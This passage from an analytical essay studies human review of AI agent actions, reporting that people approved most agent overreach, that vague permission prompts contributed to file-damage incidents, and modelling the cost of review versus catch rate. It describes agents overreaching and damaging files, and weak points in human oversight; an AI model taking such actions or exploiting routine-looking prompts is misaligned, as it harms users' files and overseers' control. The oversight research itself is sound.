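People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133. The groups weren't fully comparable, because Yan assigned the last recruits only to the rule-writing design. An 18-action session is also too short to show the benefit of sparing people dozens of prompts. But the group with the fewest prompts was no more alert than the group with the most, so a company that cuts reviews should measure how the catch rate changes.

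The other response is to improve the reviews before arguing about the ratio, which could start with what the reviewer sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, including 31 in which the prompt gave too little information. Prompts typically show a command but not its effects, so a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that a bare request for permission leaves the user essentially guessing.

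*Shall We Approve?* tested whether approvers decide better when they are shown what a command would do, but it used a language model as the approver. With a report of each command's effects, the model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and the matching command in only 1.0% of safe tasks. Without the report, it blocked the command in 61.8% of safe tasks. Nobody has shown that people would improve as much, and a tired person may not read the report.

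Whether better review is worth more than a better ratio depends on the ratio itself. The next table gives costs per 1,000 actions for the lognormal agent, assuming $1 per review, a constant catch rate of 13.6% and no reviewer fatigue.

| | If a harm costs $100 | If a harm costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost with the best threshold | $135 | $12,300 |
| Saved by no longer using the other colleague's ratio | $179 | $1,040 |
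| Saved by doubling the catch rate at no extra cost per review | $6 | $1,780 |

If harms cost little, the company gains far more from correcting the ratio than from doubling the catch rate, because most of its waste is unnecessary review. If harms are expensive, doubling the catch rate saves more than correcting even a hundredfold error in the ratio, and most of the remaining cost comes from harmful actions that reviewers look at and approve. The colleague who wants more review therefore has more reason to check first whether the reviews work.

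The catch rate is also cheap to measure, since testing reviewers with 100 planted requests costs little more than 100 reviews. If they stop 14, the true rate for such requests is probably between 8% and 22%. That narrows e to within a factor of three, while the colleagues' figures for the cost of a leaked address still differ by a factor of 100.
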